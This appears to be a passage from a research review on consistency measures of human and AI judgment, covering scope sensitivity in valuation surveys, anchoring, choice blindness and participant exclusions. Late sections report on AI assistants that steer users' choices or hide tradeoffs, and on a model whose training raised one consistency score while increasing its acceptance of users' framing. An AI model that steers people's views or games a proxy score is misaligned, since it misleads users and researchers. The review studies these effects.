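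Asking people to reconcile their conflicting answers can still be useful. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 people who had reversed their preferences and explained the conflict to them. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after the interviewer described a money pump that would exploit their answers, and two refused. The interviewer pressed harder when people resisted, so some may have changed their answers out of politeness. A better test is to give participants new pairs some weeks later, in both modes, without showing them their earlier answers. They should reverse less often than before if they have settled on a view about survival and suffering, but not if they only edited their earlier answers to match.

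## Scope sensitivity: whether numbers matter enough

Someone who would pay $80 a year to save 2,000 birds should presumably pay more to save 200,000, but it is harder to say how much more. Researchers have measured scope sensitivity for decades, mostly in surveys about the environment, and still disagree about which scores are too low.

### Scoring the response

One way to score it is as an elasticity, which compares the proportional change in the valuation with the proportional change in the quantity:

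E = ln(V₂ / V₁) / ln(Q₂ / Q₁)

Here V₁ and V₂ are the valuations of the quantities Q₁ and Q₂. Someone who puts the same value on every bird has an elasticity of 1, and someone who ignores the number has an elasticity of 0. If the quantity rises a hundredfold, the valuation rises tenfold at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 2.5-fold at an elasticity of 0.2.

In a kidney study, the valuation could be how far a difference between two patients moves the log-odds of choosing one of them, rather than an amount of money. The Bradley–Terry model can't reveal insensitivity to years of life, because it assumes every extra year counts the same. Researchers would have to estimate the effects of a 5-year gap and a 20-year gap separately. If 5 years add 0.40 to the log-odds and 20 years add 1.60, the elasticity is 1. If 20 years add only 0.60, it is 0.29.

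Rating scales limit the elasticity a study can measure. A participant who rates the importance of saving one patient at 50 out of 100 can at most double that rating for a hundred patients, so their measured elasticity can't exceed 0.15, however much more they value saving the hundred.

### Birds in oil ponds

The best-known low score comes from contingent valuation, a survey method in which people say what they would pay for something that isn't sold in a market, such as a clean river. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues gave questionnaires to 1,205 people at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. Each person read that about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 waterfowl a year died in ponds of waste oil along one of the four main US migration routes. Wire nets over the ponds would prevent these deaths but raise the price of petrol and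 most other goods. Participants then wrote down the most their household would pay each year for the nets.

The table shows the answers of the 855 people who remained after the researchers had cleaned the data.

| Birds saved each year | Share of the route's 8.5 million birds, as described | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | "much less than 1 percent" | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | "less than 1 percent" | $78 | $25 |
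| 200,000 | "about 2 percent" | $88 | $25 |

Over the full range, the elasticity of the means is ln(88/80) / ln(100), or about 0.02. The elasticity of the medians is zero. Answers varied widely between people, but a rough 95% confidence interval for the elasticity of the means is −0.05 to 0.10, so the study is unlikely to have missed a large response. The elasticity depends somewhat on the statistical model. One model estimated means of $81, $80 and $123, which give an elasticity of 0.09, while another that fitted the answers better gave 0.04.

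In a companion experiment on oil spills, people even offered less for the broader programme. One group offered $144 on average for a programme to limit the damage from small spills, and another offered $95 for one that covered both small and large spills.

The bird questionnaire may have obscured part of the difference it was designed to test. The number of birds rises a hundredfold across versions, but the percentages all sound small, so a participant who cares mainly about the population's survival could reasonably conclude that it is safe in every version. The researchers included percentages because people in earlier focus groups often calculated them themselves. Each participant also saw only one number, and few people know whether 20,000 dead waterfowl is a lot.

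### Three tests that can disagree

The simplest test is whether valuations of different quantities differ by more than chance would produce. Its result depends heavily on sample size. In the better-fitting model of the bird data, the estimated means for the smallest and largest numbers were $59 and $71, and the difference was not significant. Desvousges and colleagues calculated that it would have been significant with about 1,000 people per version. A larger sample could therefore have changed the result from a fail to a pass, although the elasticity would still have been 0.04.

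A test of adequacy checks whether the response is large enough. In 1993 an expert panel convened by NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, listed "inadequate responsiveness" to the scale of the damage among the faults that would make a survey unreliable. A year later, panel members said they were worried about implausibly small responses, and that a purely statistical definition of adequacy depends "foolishly" on sample size. They did not say what elasticity would be plausible.

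The adding-up test avoids having to choose a figure. It requires that

V(A and B) = V(A) + V(B, once A is in place)

Suppose a household would pay $60 to clean one lake and, once that lake is clean and paid for, another $25 to clean a second. It should then be willing to pay $85 to clean both. A household that offers only $60 for both fails this test, and so does one that answers $30 to all three questions. The diminishing value of clean lakes can't explain either failure, because the amount offered for the second lake already reflects it.

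But answers can pass the adding-up test without being very sensitive to numbers. If the household would pay $60 for the first lake, only $3 for the second, and $63 for the pair, its answers add up perfectly, but its elasticity is 0.07.

### Oil companies, governments and their economists

Researchers developed these tests partly in preparation for lawsuits. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the damages Exxon might have to pay depended on whether surveys could measure how much people value nature they would never visit. Alaska hired economists to estimate this value, and Exxon hired others to challenge the estimates. Exxon funded the bird study, but Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, wrote in 2010 that the team had chosen its lines of research without pressure or guidance from the company. In the same edition, William Desvousges recalled that the team had responded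 to a request for proposals that listed topics of interest to Exxon, and that the flat result was a surprise.

Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, defended contingent valuation. By Carson's count, researchers had run more than 30 tests that gave different quantities to independent samples, far more than the critics acknowledged. Carson blamed insensitivity mainly on vague or implausible questions. For example, researchers might ask one group about buying a habitat to protect five endangered species and another about buying it to protect two of them. People in the second group may realise that the purchase would protect all five, and so offer the same amount.

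Carson also re-examined a famous early example. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had reported that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in those of one small area. Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found that residents would pay 50% more. That is more than "slightly", but it is still a small response if Ontario has many times as many lakes as the area. If it has a hundred times as many, the elasticity is 0.09. Carson replied that economic theory predicts the direction of the difference but not its size.

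The size of the response to scope became the main issue after Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) reviewed the existing tests in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*. They concluded that only three studies made it possible to judge whether the response was large enough, and that it was too small in all three. One of these studies had passed the usual statistical test. Its researchers replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) that the reviewers had misread the scenarios and that the criteria for adequacy could not be applied to their study. If they are right, only two studies in the review provide evidence of inadequate responses, and both were at least 19 years old when the review appeared.

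*Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* (Whitehead, 2016) proposed elasticities as a more practical way to judge the size of a scope effect. In a later essay, *They doth protest too much, methinks* (2024), Whitehead objected to how the 2012 review sorted studies into "pass", "fail" and "mixed". One of Whitehead's papers counted as a pass. The submitted version had reported analyses with and without a significant effect, but a referee called this "nonsense", so the published version contained a single analysis that passed. Another of Whitehead's papers kept its full range of results and counted as mixed. Counting passes therefore partly measures what journals allow researchers to report.

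In *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015) found that the values people placed on the parts of a package of water quality improvements did not add up to the value they placed on the whole. They concluded that either the survey had failed to elicit truthful answers or people's true preferences don't fit standard economic theory. Whitehead disputed the quality of the data and, at first, argued that the responses had not really failed the test because the confidence intervals for the whole and the sum of the parts overlapped. Whitehead later admitted that this was a mistake. Two estimates can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap, as with estimates of $100 and $130 that each have a standard error of $10.

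Whitehead now argues that a better method gives an interval for the whole package wide enough to include the sum of the parts. That would undermine the claim that the test failed, but such a wide interval can't show that the values add up either.

According to Whitehead, BP funded the three economists' criticism of contingent valuation after its 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, although their 2012 review arose from an unrelated damage case. Whitehead consulted for the State of Florida on damages from the spill. Both sides had clients with a stake in the answer, which is a reason to check their choices of analysis closely, since those choices can greatly affect the results.

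### One survey, several verdicts

Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, analysed a survey about oil spills in Norway's Lofoten Islands. Each of 1,400 people read about one of four spills, which would soil between 5 and 400 kilometres of coast, and said whether they would pay a certain yearly tax to prevent it. In every analysis in the table, people would pay significantly more to prevent the largest spill than the smallest. As an overall test, Lopes and Kipperberg compared all six pairs of spills, averaged the p-values, and counted an average below 0.10 as a pass, though such an average doesn't have the usual meaning of a p-value.

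The last column applies the logarithmic formula to their estimates.

| Analysis | Smallest spill (kroner) | Largest spill (kroner) | Average p-value | Arc elasticity | Logarithmic elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,086 | 1,869 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Assumes that extra damage matters less and less | 1,086 | 1,859 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Adjusts for how likely people thought each spill was | 1,020 | 2,394 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
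| Makes no assumption about how valuations are distributed | 1,141 | 1,327 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Lopes and Kipperberg consider an elasticity of 0.2 adequate, and their baseline analysis passes with 0.27. But they use the arc elasticity, which divides each change by the midpoint between the two values:

E = [(V₂ − V₁) / V̄] / [(Q₂ − Q₁) / Q̄]

Over a wide range, the arc elasticity barely depends on how far apart the quantities are, because its denominator can never exceed 2. If the largest spill had polluted 4,000 kilometres of coast and people had offered the same amounts, the arc elasticity would still be 0.27, while the logarithmic elasticity would fall from 0.12 to 0.08. None of the four analyses reaches 0.2 by the logarithmic formula.

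The choice of participants also affects measured scope sensitivity. Lopes and Kipperberg excluded 354 people who gave only invalid reasons for their answers, and including them weakened the response to scope. One of the invalid reasons was being willing to pay for all good environmental purposes. People who say this are probably among the least likely to care about the size of a spill, so excluding them would raise the score even if no one else's answers changed.

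### Good reasons for a weak response

Lopes and Kipperberg also list standards other economists have used. Some accept any elasticity significantly above zero, while others suggest a minimum of 0.2 or 0.5. Standard theory allows any value between 0 and 1. No study can settle which standard is right, because people can have good reasons to respond less than proportionally.

Household budgets are the most obvious reason why the amount people will pay doesn't rise in proportion to the number of animals saved. If a household would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds, proportionality would require $8,000 for 200,000. Most households couldn't spare that, however much they cared. This explanation doesn't apply when participants decide how a hospital should treat its patients, since they aren't spending their own money.

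Additional units may also matter less. Lopes and Kipperberg cite a study in which people would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares of giant panda habitat, but almost nothing for another hectare once there were 200. This pattern makes sense if the aim is to keep a species alive. It is harder to defend for human lives, because the hundredth patient has as much to lose as the first. Some views justify an elasticity above 1. Someone who considers extinction a special loss may value saving all of the last 2,000 birds of a species far more than twice as much as saving half of them.

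People may doubt that a large programme would work, or that a large disaster will happen. If they scale their valuation by a probability p, the measured elasticity becomes

E + ln(p₂ / p₁) / ln(Q₂ / Q₁)

In the Lofoten questionnaire, each spill was described as certain to happen within ten years without new measures, but on average participants put the probability at 54% for the smallest spill and 27% for the largest. If they had reduced their offers in proportion to these probabilities, the logarithmic elasticity would have been 0.16 too low. Researchers can ask participants for these probabilities, as this survey did, and adjust for them.

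Some moral views reject simple addition. In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek argued that numbers alone give no reason to save five strangers instead of one, and proposed tossing a coin. T. M. Scanlon's view is less radical. In one of his examples, a worker at a television station is receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon holds that the station should rescue him however many viewers there are. Someone who agrees will have an elasticity of zero for the number of viewers but may still think it worse for two workers to suffer than one. A careless participant would probably ignore both numbers, so a study that varies both can distinguish careless participants from those who agree with Scanlon. It can't distinguish a careless participant from a follower of Taurek without asking for their reasons.

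### Asking about one child first

Small changes to the questions can also affect how much numbers seem to matter. In *Unit Asking*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) asked people how much they would give to help one needy person before having them decide how much to give to a group. This greatly increased donations to the group. In one scenario, a kindergarten principal wanted to buy Christmas gifts for 20 children from poor families. People asked only about one child offered about $15, and people asked only about all 20 offered about $18, an elasticity of 0.06. Hsee and colleagues' explanation is that people ignore the number at first but, once they have named an amount for one child, try to be consistent with it.

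The Association for Psychological Science's *Bringing In More Donations to the Cause* describes a real fund-raiser in which 101 wealthy business students could support the research of 70 doctoral students. Asking them first about one doctoral student raised donations by more than 500%. Simmons (2013), in *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations*, repeated the kindergarten scenario twice and found the same effect both times, though much smaller (0.24 and 0.48 standard deviations, compared with 0.88 in the original). In both replications, people who saw only one number offered more for 20 children than for one, so they were more sensitive to the number than the original participants.

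A way of asking can raise donations without making donors more sensitive to numbers. Suppose people offer $15 for one child and then $40 for a group, whether it has 5, 20 or 50 members. Comparing one child with 20 gives an elasticity of 0.33, but comparing groups of 5 and 50 gives zero. Maier, Caviola and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating (sequential) unit asking*, found a similar pattern. Across four studies with 2,045 people, asking about one person first raised donations, but they found no evidence that larger groups then received more. Asking about the number in steps, up to the full group, raised donations further in three of the four studies but didn't make people more sensitive to group size either. In a fifth study, 537 people answered contingent valuation questions instead of donation questions, and they were sensitive to numbers however the researchers asked.

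Later experiments, with 3,442 people in all, suggest that even the boost depends on what the earlier question is about. Participants imagined working for an aid organisation and rated their motivation to fund a project on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first two experiments, rating a separate, smaller project first either lowered their motivation to help the larger group or made no clear difference. In the third, motivation to help 20 children averaged 82 without an earlier question, 80 after a question about a separate project for one child, and 87 after a question about one of the same 20 children. After rating the separate project, people may have felt that they had already done their part. The group in the third experiment always had 20 children, so the experiment didn't test whether people would respond more to a larger number.

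### One number each, or the whole list

Kahneman argued in the 1980s that researchers had overlooked scope insensitivity because they showed the same people several quantities. By contrast, Boyle, looking back on the bird study, complained that a survey showing each person only one quantity is harder than shopping in a market, where people can compare the alternatives before they buy.

Showing participants a list of quantities strongly suggests that the number should matter. Someone who sees 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds in a column may write $10, $20 and $30 because rising answers look sensible. Those answers have an elasticity of 0.24, more than ten times that of the bird study's means, but the participant may not have thought about birds at all. Researchers can check for this by also varying a number that shouldn't matter, such as how many companies make the nets. A participant whose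 payments rise with that number too is probably reacting to the figures on the page, as people do to arbitrary anchors.

A list has the advantage of giving each participant a score, and a wide range of quantities makes that score more precise. If a person's answers typically vary at random by a factor of 1.5, the standard error of their elasticity is about 0.25 when two quantities are ten times apart and 0.12 when they are a hundred times apart. Participants in the war dilemma also saw many combinations of numbers, so researchers could tell that individuals responded to the numbers.

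When each person is asked about only one quantity, researchers can score only the group, and the group's score is not the average of its members' scores. Suppose everyone would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds. To save 200,000 birds, nine people in ten would still pay $80, and the tenth would pay $8,000. The average individual elasticity is 0.10, but the mean payment rises from $80 to $872, which gives the group an elasticity of 0.52. The median payment stays at $80. Reporting both the mean and the median would reveal that a few large payments raised the group's score.

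A value-elicitation study can combine the two designs by asking each participant about one randomly chosen quantity first, then showing them the others. The first answers show how sensitive the group is to quantity without a comparison, and the full set gives each participant a sensitivity score. Participants should then be free to revise their first answer, since they may not have known whether the number they saw was large. If someone's valuations still barely change with quantity, researchers can ask why. If the person answers that "the species will survive either way", researchers can ask about a species close to extinction, where the same person's valuations should change much more with quantity.

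## How scores can rise without better judgment

Several consistency scores can rise at once without anyone's judgment improving. This can happen when participants stick to whatever they said first, researchers remove people whose answers don't fit, or AI assistants supply the answers. A participant who does well on several measures may therefore seem more trustworthy than one who does well on a single measure without having better judgment.

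### An arbitrary start, then orderly answers

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard and a bottle of wine. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. For the keyboard, students with digits in the top fifth offered $56 on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Their answers would show almost no violations on a test of transitivity.

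In one experiment, 90 students heard a sample of an unpleasant noise, and each considered a price made from their social security number. They then named the payment they would need to hear the noise again for different lengths of time, some starting with the shortest and others with the longest. Students with numbers below the median asked for $3.55 on average, and the others asked for $5.76.

| Length of noise | Average price when asked first | Average price when asked last |
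|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 600 seconds | $5.16 | $7.15 |

The elasticity of price with respect to length is 0.17 using only first answers, but 0.36 within the ascending sequence and 0.53 within the descending one. Students therefore looked two to three times as sensitive to length once they had an earlier answer to fit. The 300-second noise, which everyone priced second, averaged $5.56 in one order and $3.65 in the other. Comparing lengths may have helped students judge, but it can't explain that difference. As Ariely and colleagues point out, people who remember all their choices and accept transitivity will never violate it, so their orderly choices need not come from preferences they already had.

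Later studies differ on how easily an arbitrary number sets the level of people's prices. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Maniadis, Levine and Fudenberg (2012) found very weak effects for common goods and none for lotteries. Another team repeated one of the noise experiments and reported that it failed to replicate, because the 29% gap in prices between high and low anchors was not significant. In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, on the blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied that the new data were too imprecise to tell a sizeable effect from none. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, so they had little room to fall.

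The disagreement may depend on whether people think the number is informative. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2019) had 316 people roll a die to produce their own anchor for a bottle of wine. People with anchors in the top fifth asked for only 7% more than those in the bottom fifth, a difference that chance could easily produce. Ioannidis and colleagues also reviewed 19 studies that used real payments. Anchors had no effect when they were plainly random, but a sizeable effect when participants could take them as informative. In one earlier study, about a third of participants thought that even their social security number was informative. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger meta-analysis of all kinds of judgments, found an average gap of 0.83 standard deviations between high and low anchors, with weaker or no effects for random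 numbers.

People filling in a questionnaire seldom see its numbers as random, so an example answer in the instructions looks like a hint. Suppose a survey about allocating kidneys asks how many extra years of life would outweigh having one, two or three dependents. The researchers could use 2 years in the worked example for a random half of participants and 10 years for the rest. If the 10-year group gives higher answers to all three questions, but they rise just as steadily with the number of dependents, the steady rise is no evidence that participants arrived with an exchange rate between years and dependents in mind.

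### Defending answers they never gave

People will also fit their views to an answer that someone else has falsely attributed to them. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. When participants turned the page, a slip carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that they should be permitted to. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which the trick had reversed.

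Participants missed just over half of the reversals, even though the researchers counted them as having noticed if they said afterwards that something had felt wrong. Of the 160 people, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer, and 53% argued against their own view so clearly that three independent raters all agreed they had done so. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing. Even when the original rating was at the very end of the scale, participants missed nearly a third of the reversals.

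Although "forbidden" and "permitted" are easy to confuse on a form, misreading is a less likely explanation because the experimenter summed up each position aloud before asking for reasons. Hall and colleagues are also reluctant to conclude that participants had no real attitudes on these issues, because half of the Swedish population would then have no articulated attitudes about the most prominent moral issues of the day. They suggest that some of the flexibility may be healthy openness on hard questions.

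People who accept a false answer as their own can still hold it a week later. In an experiment with 140 people, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018, *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*) used a tablet that moved two of each participant's ratings across the midpoint of the scale. When participants accepted a false rating, their new rating was on the false side 73% of the time a few minutes later and 41% of the time a week later. For ratings that the tablet left alone, the figures were 11% and 12%.

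Those comparisons exaggerate the effect somewhat, because people mostly accepted false ratings on issues where they were already less confident. Of all the altered ratings, including those that participants corrected, about 43% were on the false side after a few minutes and 26% after a week. The tablet randomly selected which ratings to alter, so this comparison is fair, and the effect is still large.

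Participants shifted further toward the false answer when they had explained it. This is a concern for reflection studies, which deliberately ask for reasons. If the software displays the wrong earlier answer, a participant who defends it may later repeat it, and their new answer will then match an earlier answer they never gave.

A good explanation won't reveal the problem either. When raters guessed participants' positions from their explanations alone, the guesses correlated at 0.59 with genuine answers and at 0.71 with reversed ones. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that people also missed reversals in the kind of task that companies use to train AI systems. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses. When the page asking them to justify their choice showed the response they had rejected, they failed to notice 91% of the time. Researchers can estimate how far their own participants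 would go along with a false record by reversing a few answers in a pilot, with ethical approval and a full explanation afterwards. In the main study, they can leave earlier answers off the screen when they repeat an item.

### Looking consistent

Showing participants their earlier answers can raise their consistency scores even when nobody deceives them, because people generally want to appear consistent and can copy what is on the screen. Researchers can measure this effect by showing earlier answers to a random half of participants. If that half changes its answers on 6% of repeated items and the other half on 18%, the display accounts for 12 percentage points of the apparent stability.

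Some language models also rely on seeing their earlier answers to stay consistent. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) describes a model that tended to stick to its earlier answer when that answer was visible, but not when the researchers attributed it to another model. Wu told 15 models, in a neutral tone, that they had preferred the response they had actually rejected. With their original reasoning still in the conversation, nine almost never accepted this. When Wu removed the reasoning and kept only the choice, DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of the false claims to 51.7%. Three other models also became significantly worse at rejecting the claims, while six still rejected almost all of them. Researchers should therefore repeat an item in a fresh conversation, where the model can't see its earlier answer.

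Participants who can't see their earlier answers can also look consistent easily by deciding on a single feature. Suppose someone weighs several features of each kidney patient and has an error rate of 0.20 on hard items. They will reverse their answer on 32% of repeats and produce cycles in 16% of trios. If they switch to choosing whoever has waited longer, and err only 2% of the time, those rates fall to 4% and 2%. Their answers will also stay the same when the questions are reworded. Some of the steadiest participants in Keswani and colleagues' study came to rely increasingly on a single feature, for reasons that could not be inferred from their choices.

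Researchers can test whether participants use a waiting-time rule merely for convenience by including pairs in which both patients have waited equally long. A participant with no other view will answer these almost at random, but one with a ready tiebreaker will still answer consistently. The study therefore also needs a pair in which the patient who has waited longer would gain almost nothing from the kidney. Participants who sincerely believe waiting time should decide will still choose that patient, while those who adopted the rule to get through sixty items probably won't.

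### Removing people who don't fit

Researchers can raise a sample's consistency scores after collecting the data by deleting participants whose answers seem inconsistent. Health economists used to delete participants from choice experiments if they preferred an option that was worse in every respect, or if they always chose based on one attribute. Emily Lancsar and Jordan Louviere argued against this practice in 2006, partly because people may have reasons for choices that look odd. For example, a participant who picks the more expensive of two otherwise identical treatments may suspect that the cheaper one is worse. Deleting such people can remove valid preferences and bias the sample, and it leaves less data to analyze. It also isn't always necessary, because the statistical models used in these experiments already allow for some random error.

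The bias can be large when consistency and values are correlated. Suppose half of a kidney study's participants care only about waiting time and have an error rate of 0.02. The other half weigh waiting time and years of life gained equally, which makes their choices harder and raises their error rate to 0.20. If the researchers drop everyone who changes their answer on any of six repeated items, they keep 79% of the first group but only 10% of the second. The average weight on waiting time rises from 75% to 94%, and a hospital that used the result would give little weight to years of life gained.

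The flip rate on the six items falls from 18% to zero because the researchers excluded everyone who flipped. On new items, the remaining participants would flip about 7% of the time. Researchers who exclude participants based on one set of answers should therefore compute the reported score from a different set.

Exclusions don't always change a study's conclusion. In the wine experiment, Ioannidis and colleagues removed the 16% of participants whose stated price contradicted their earlier yes-or-no answer. The estimated effect of a one-euro rise in the anchor went from 2 cents to minus 1.5 cents, and neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. They could show this only because they reported both analyses. Dolan and Tsuchiya's exclusions, by contrast, were certain to make person trade-offs look more coherent.

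Removing people who failed an instruction such as "select the third option" is easier to defend than removing people who gave unusual moral answers. Even so, researchers should write down the exclusion rule in advance and compare the views of the people they removed with those of the people they kept.

### When the score measures the assistant

An AI assistant can openly do most of what the experiments above did covertly. It can remind a participant of earlier answers, propose a simple principle that covers them, or draft the next answer. If it makes the same suggestion each time an item appears, a participant who accepts its suggestions on half of the items will change their answers half as often, whether or not the suggestions are good. Remembering their earlier answers to those items would have the same effect.

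The early worry was about assistants that contradicted themselves. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl reported that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. People who read its advice before judging a trolley problem moved towards that advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them. Madur found that newer models mostly give the same verdict when the wording changes. That makes them better advisers in one respect, but they can also make a participant's answers more consistent with each other and many participants' answers more like those of one model.

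People still change their minds readily. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) tested younger and older adults with AI-written arguments against their judgments of two trolley problems. 32% of participants reversed their judgment about flipping the switch, and 37% reversed theirs about pushing the man. In the earlier experiment with sacrificial dilemmas, which supplied no arguments, about 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint within a week. The designs differ too much to treat the gap between these figures as the effect of the arguments. The 2026 study also had no group that read counterarguments from a person, so it can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the arguments. Some of the reversals may also have been improvements in judgment.

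An assistant with a fixed moral outlook is a greater risk to consistency scores. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes an experiment with one chatbot built to be deontological and another built to be utilitarian. The researchers measured participants' leanings towards each theory and then their support for 11 invented government policies, to see whether changes in moral outlook carried over to politics. If a chatbot persuades someone to adopt a single theory, their answers will probably become more consistent, whichever theory it is.

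Assistants that remember their users can narrow a choice before the participant sees it. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested what happens when an assistant's memory contains a preference the user never stated. On questions that depended on the user's values, two models picked an option without explaining the tradeoff in 80–95% of their answers, but never did so with a neutral memory. A participant who accepted such an answer every time would look perfectly consistent without having been shown a tradeoff to weigh.

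Researchers can test whether an assistant is contributing to a rise in consistency by randomly giving participants assistants that favour opposing principles. If both groups become more consistent but each moves towards its own assistant's principle, the rise can't show that participants discovered what they already valued. Participants should also answer some new items without the assistant. If their scores then return to their starting level, the extra consistency came from the assistant.

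### Training a model to argue well

In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind reported an experiment in which one consistency score improved sharply but other signs of good judgment did not. They wanted to improve a small language model's moral judgment by rewarding it for good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to check that each one involved two duties that no action could satisfy together. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, and wrote eight answers each time.

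The model then judged its own answers in pairs, and the training rewarded the ones it preferred. It saw every pair in both orders, and a preference that changed with the order counted as a tie. The model was a decent judge to start with. On arguments written by people, it agreed with human raters in 78.5% of the pairs where its preference didn't depend on order.

The researchers tested the model on three sets of questions that it had not trained on. They also tried the original model with four example answers in its instructions and no training.

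| Test | Original model | After training | Original model with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

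Training more than halved the effect of order and made the model much more direct. Its answers used "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "though" less often. But it sided with the narrator about as often as before, accepted users' framing more often, and did slightly worse on fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts adopts the premise in the user's question because it is the easiest one available.

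The four examples show the same pattern more clearly, with one exception. They nearly eliminated the effect of order and made the model side with the narrator less often, but the model accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases. It also called 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas impossible to resolve, up from 5.

Two variations on the training, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, reduced the effect of order about as much as the main version did, but left the model siding with the narrator more often. The researchers trained only one size of model, once in each version, so chance variation in training could account for some of the smaller differences. Language models also scored the acceptance of framing. Scores from two of the language models showed that it rose, but differed widely on how common it was. Picking the moral of a fable is also at best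 an indirect test of how well someone would make decisions such as who should receive a kidney.

The title's contrast between consistency and validity also needs qualifying, because the test of siding with the narrator is itself a measure of invariance. It presents a conflict from each party's point of view, and a model that tells both parties they are right contradicts itself, just as it does when it changes its verdict after the options are swapped. The training improved one measure of invariance and left another almost unchanged.

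Even the improvement in handling order was confined to one task. When the same model judged other people's arguments, its preference changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs after training, up from 29.9% before. Anyone who selects or trains an assistant on a consistency score should therefore also test it on a different task and with a different irrelevant change, and include some questions with a false premise that a good adviser would reject.

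## Whether the measures agree with each other and predict anything else

If all six measures reflected one trait, researchers would need to collect only the easiest one. The studies of kidney patients, sacrificial dilemmas and the war dilemma can't show whether they do, because each gave its participants only one or two of the measures. The larger kidney study, by Keswani and colleagues, comes closest. About 74% of its participants were in the same half of the sample on both the stability of their answers and the stability of their fitted models, compared with 50% if the two scores had been unrelated. But some agreement was to be expected, because both scores measure stability over time and slips lower both.

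Evidence on other kinds of consistency comes mostly from research on everyday decisions, which may not carry over to moral ones.

### Six tasks for decision-making competence

In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff published a battery of tests called Adult Decision-Making Competence. Only two of its six tasks are clearly consistency measures. In one, people rate 14 options twice, once described in terms of gains and once in terms of losses. In the other, they estimate probabilities that should be consistent with each other. For example, someone who gives a 30% chance of having a car accident next year should give a 70% chance of not having one. The other four tasks mostly compare answers with a fact or a stated rule.

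Bavolar (2013) reports the original study's reliabilities (Cronbach's alpha) alongside new ones in *Validation of the Adult Decision-Making Competence in Slovak students*. In *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence*, Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018) followed 146 people who took a youth version of the measure at age 19 and the adult version at 30.

| Task | What earns a high score | Alpha, original study | Correlation over 11 years |
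|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to framing | Same rating for gains and losses | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Consistency in risk perception | Probabilities that fit together | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Resistance to sunk costs | Ignoring what is already spent | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Applying decision rules | Picking the product that a given rule selects | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Under/overconfidence | Confidence that matches accuracy | 0.77 | −0.03 |
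| Recognising social norms | Knowing which acts one's peers condone | 0.64 | 0.29 |

The two consistency tasks correlated at 0.25 in the original study and at 0.36 among Bavolar's 508 students. With correlations that low, someone in the top half on one task has only about a 60% chance of being in the top half on the other. Random error hides part of the relationship. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas gives an estimate for error-free scores:

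0.25 / √(0.62 × 0.72) = 0.37

Among the Slovak students, resisting framing and judging probabilities consistently correlate at 0.49. The two skills are related, but a person can easily have one without the other.

Across all 15 pairs of tasks, the average correlation was 0.21 in the original study, 0.26 in Slovakia and 0.15 among the 214 people whom Parker and colleagues tested at age 30. These averages may be slightly too high, because the researchers dropped a seventh task partly because it correlated poorly with the rest. That task, an invariance measure, checked whether people made the same choice when a gamble came in one stage or two. In *The Network Structure of Decision-Making Competence in Chinese Adults*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2020) say it is still controversial whether a single general ability underlies the tasks.

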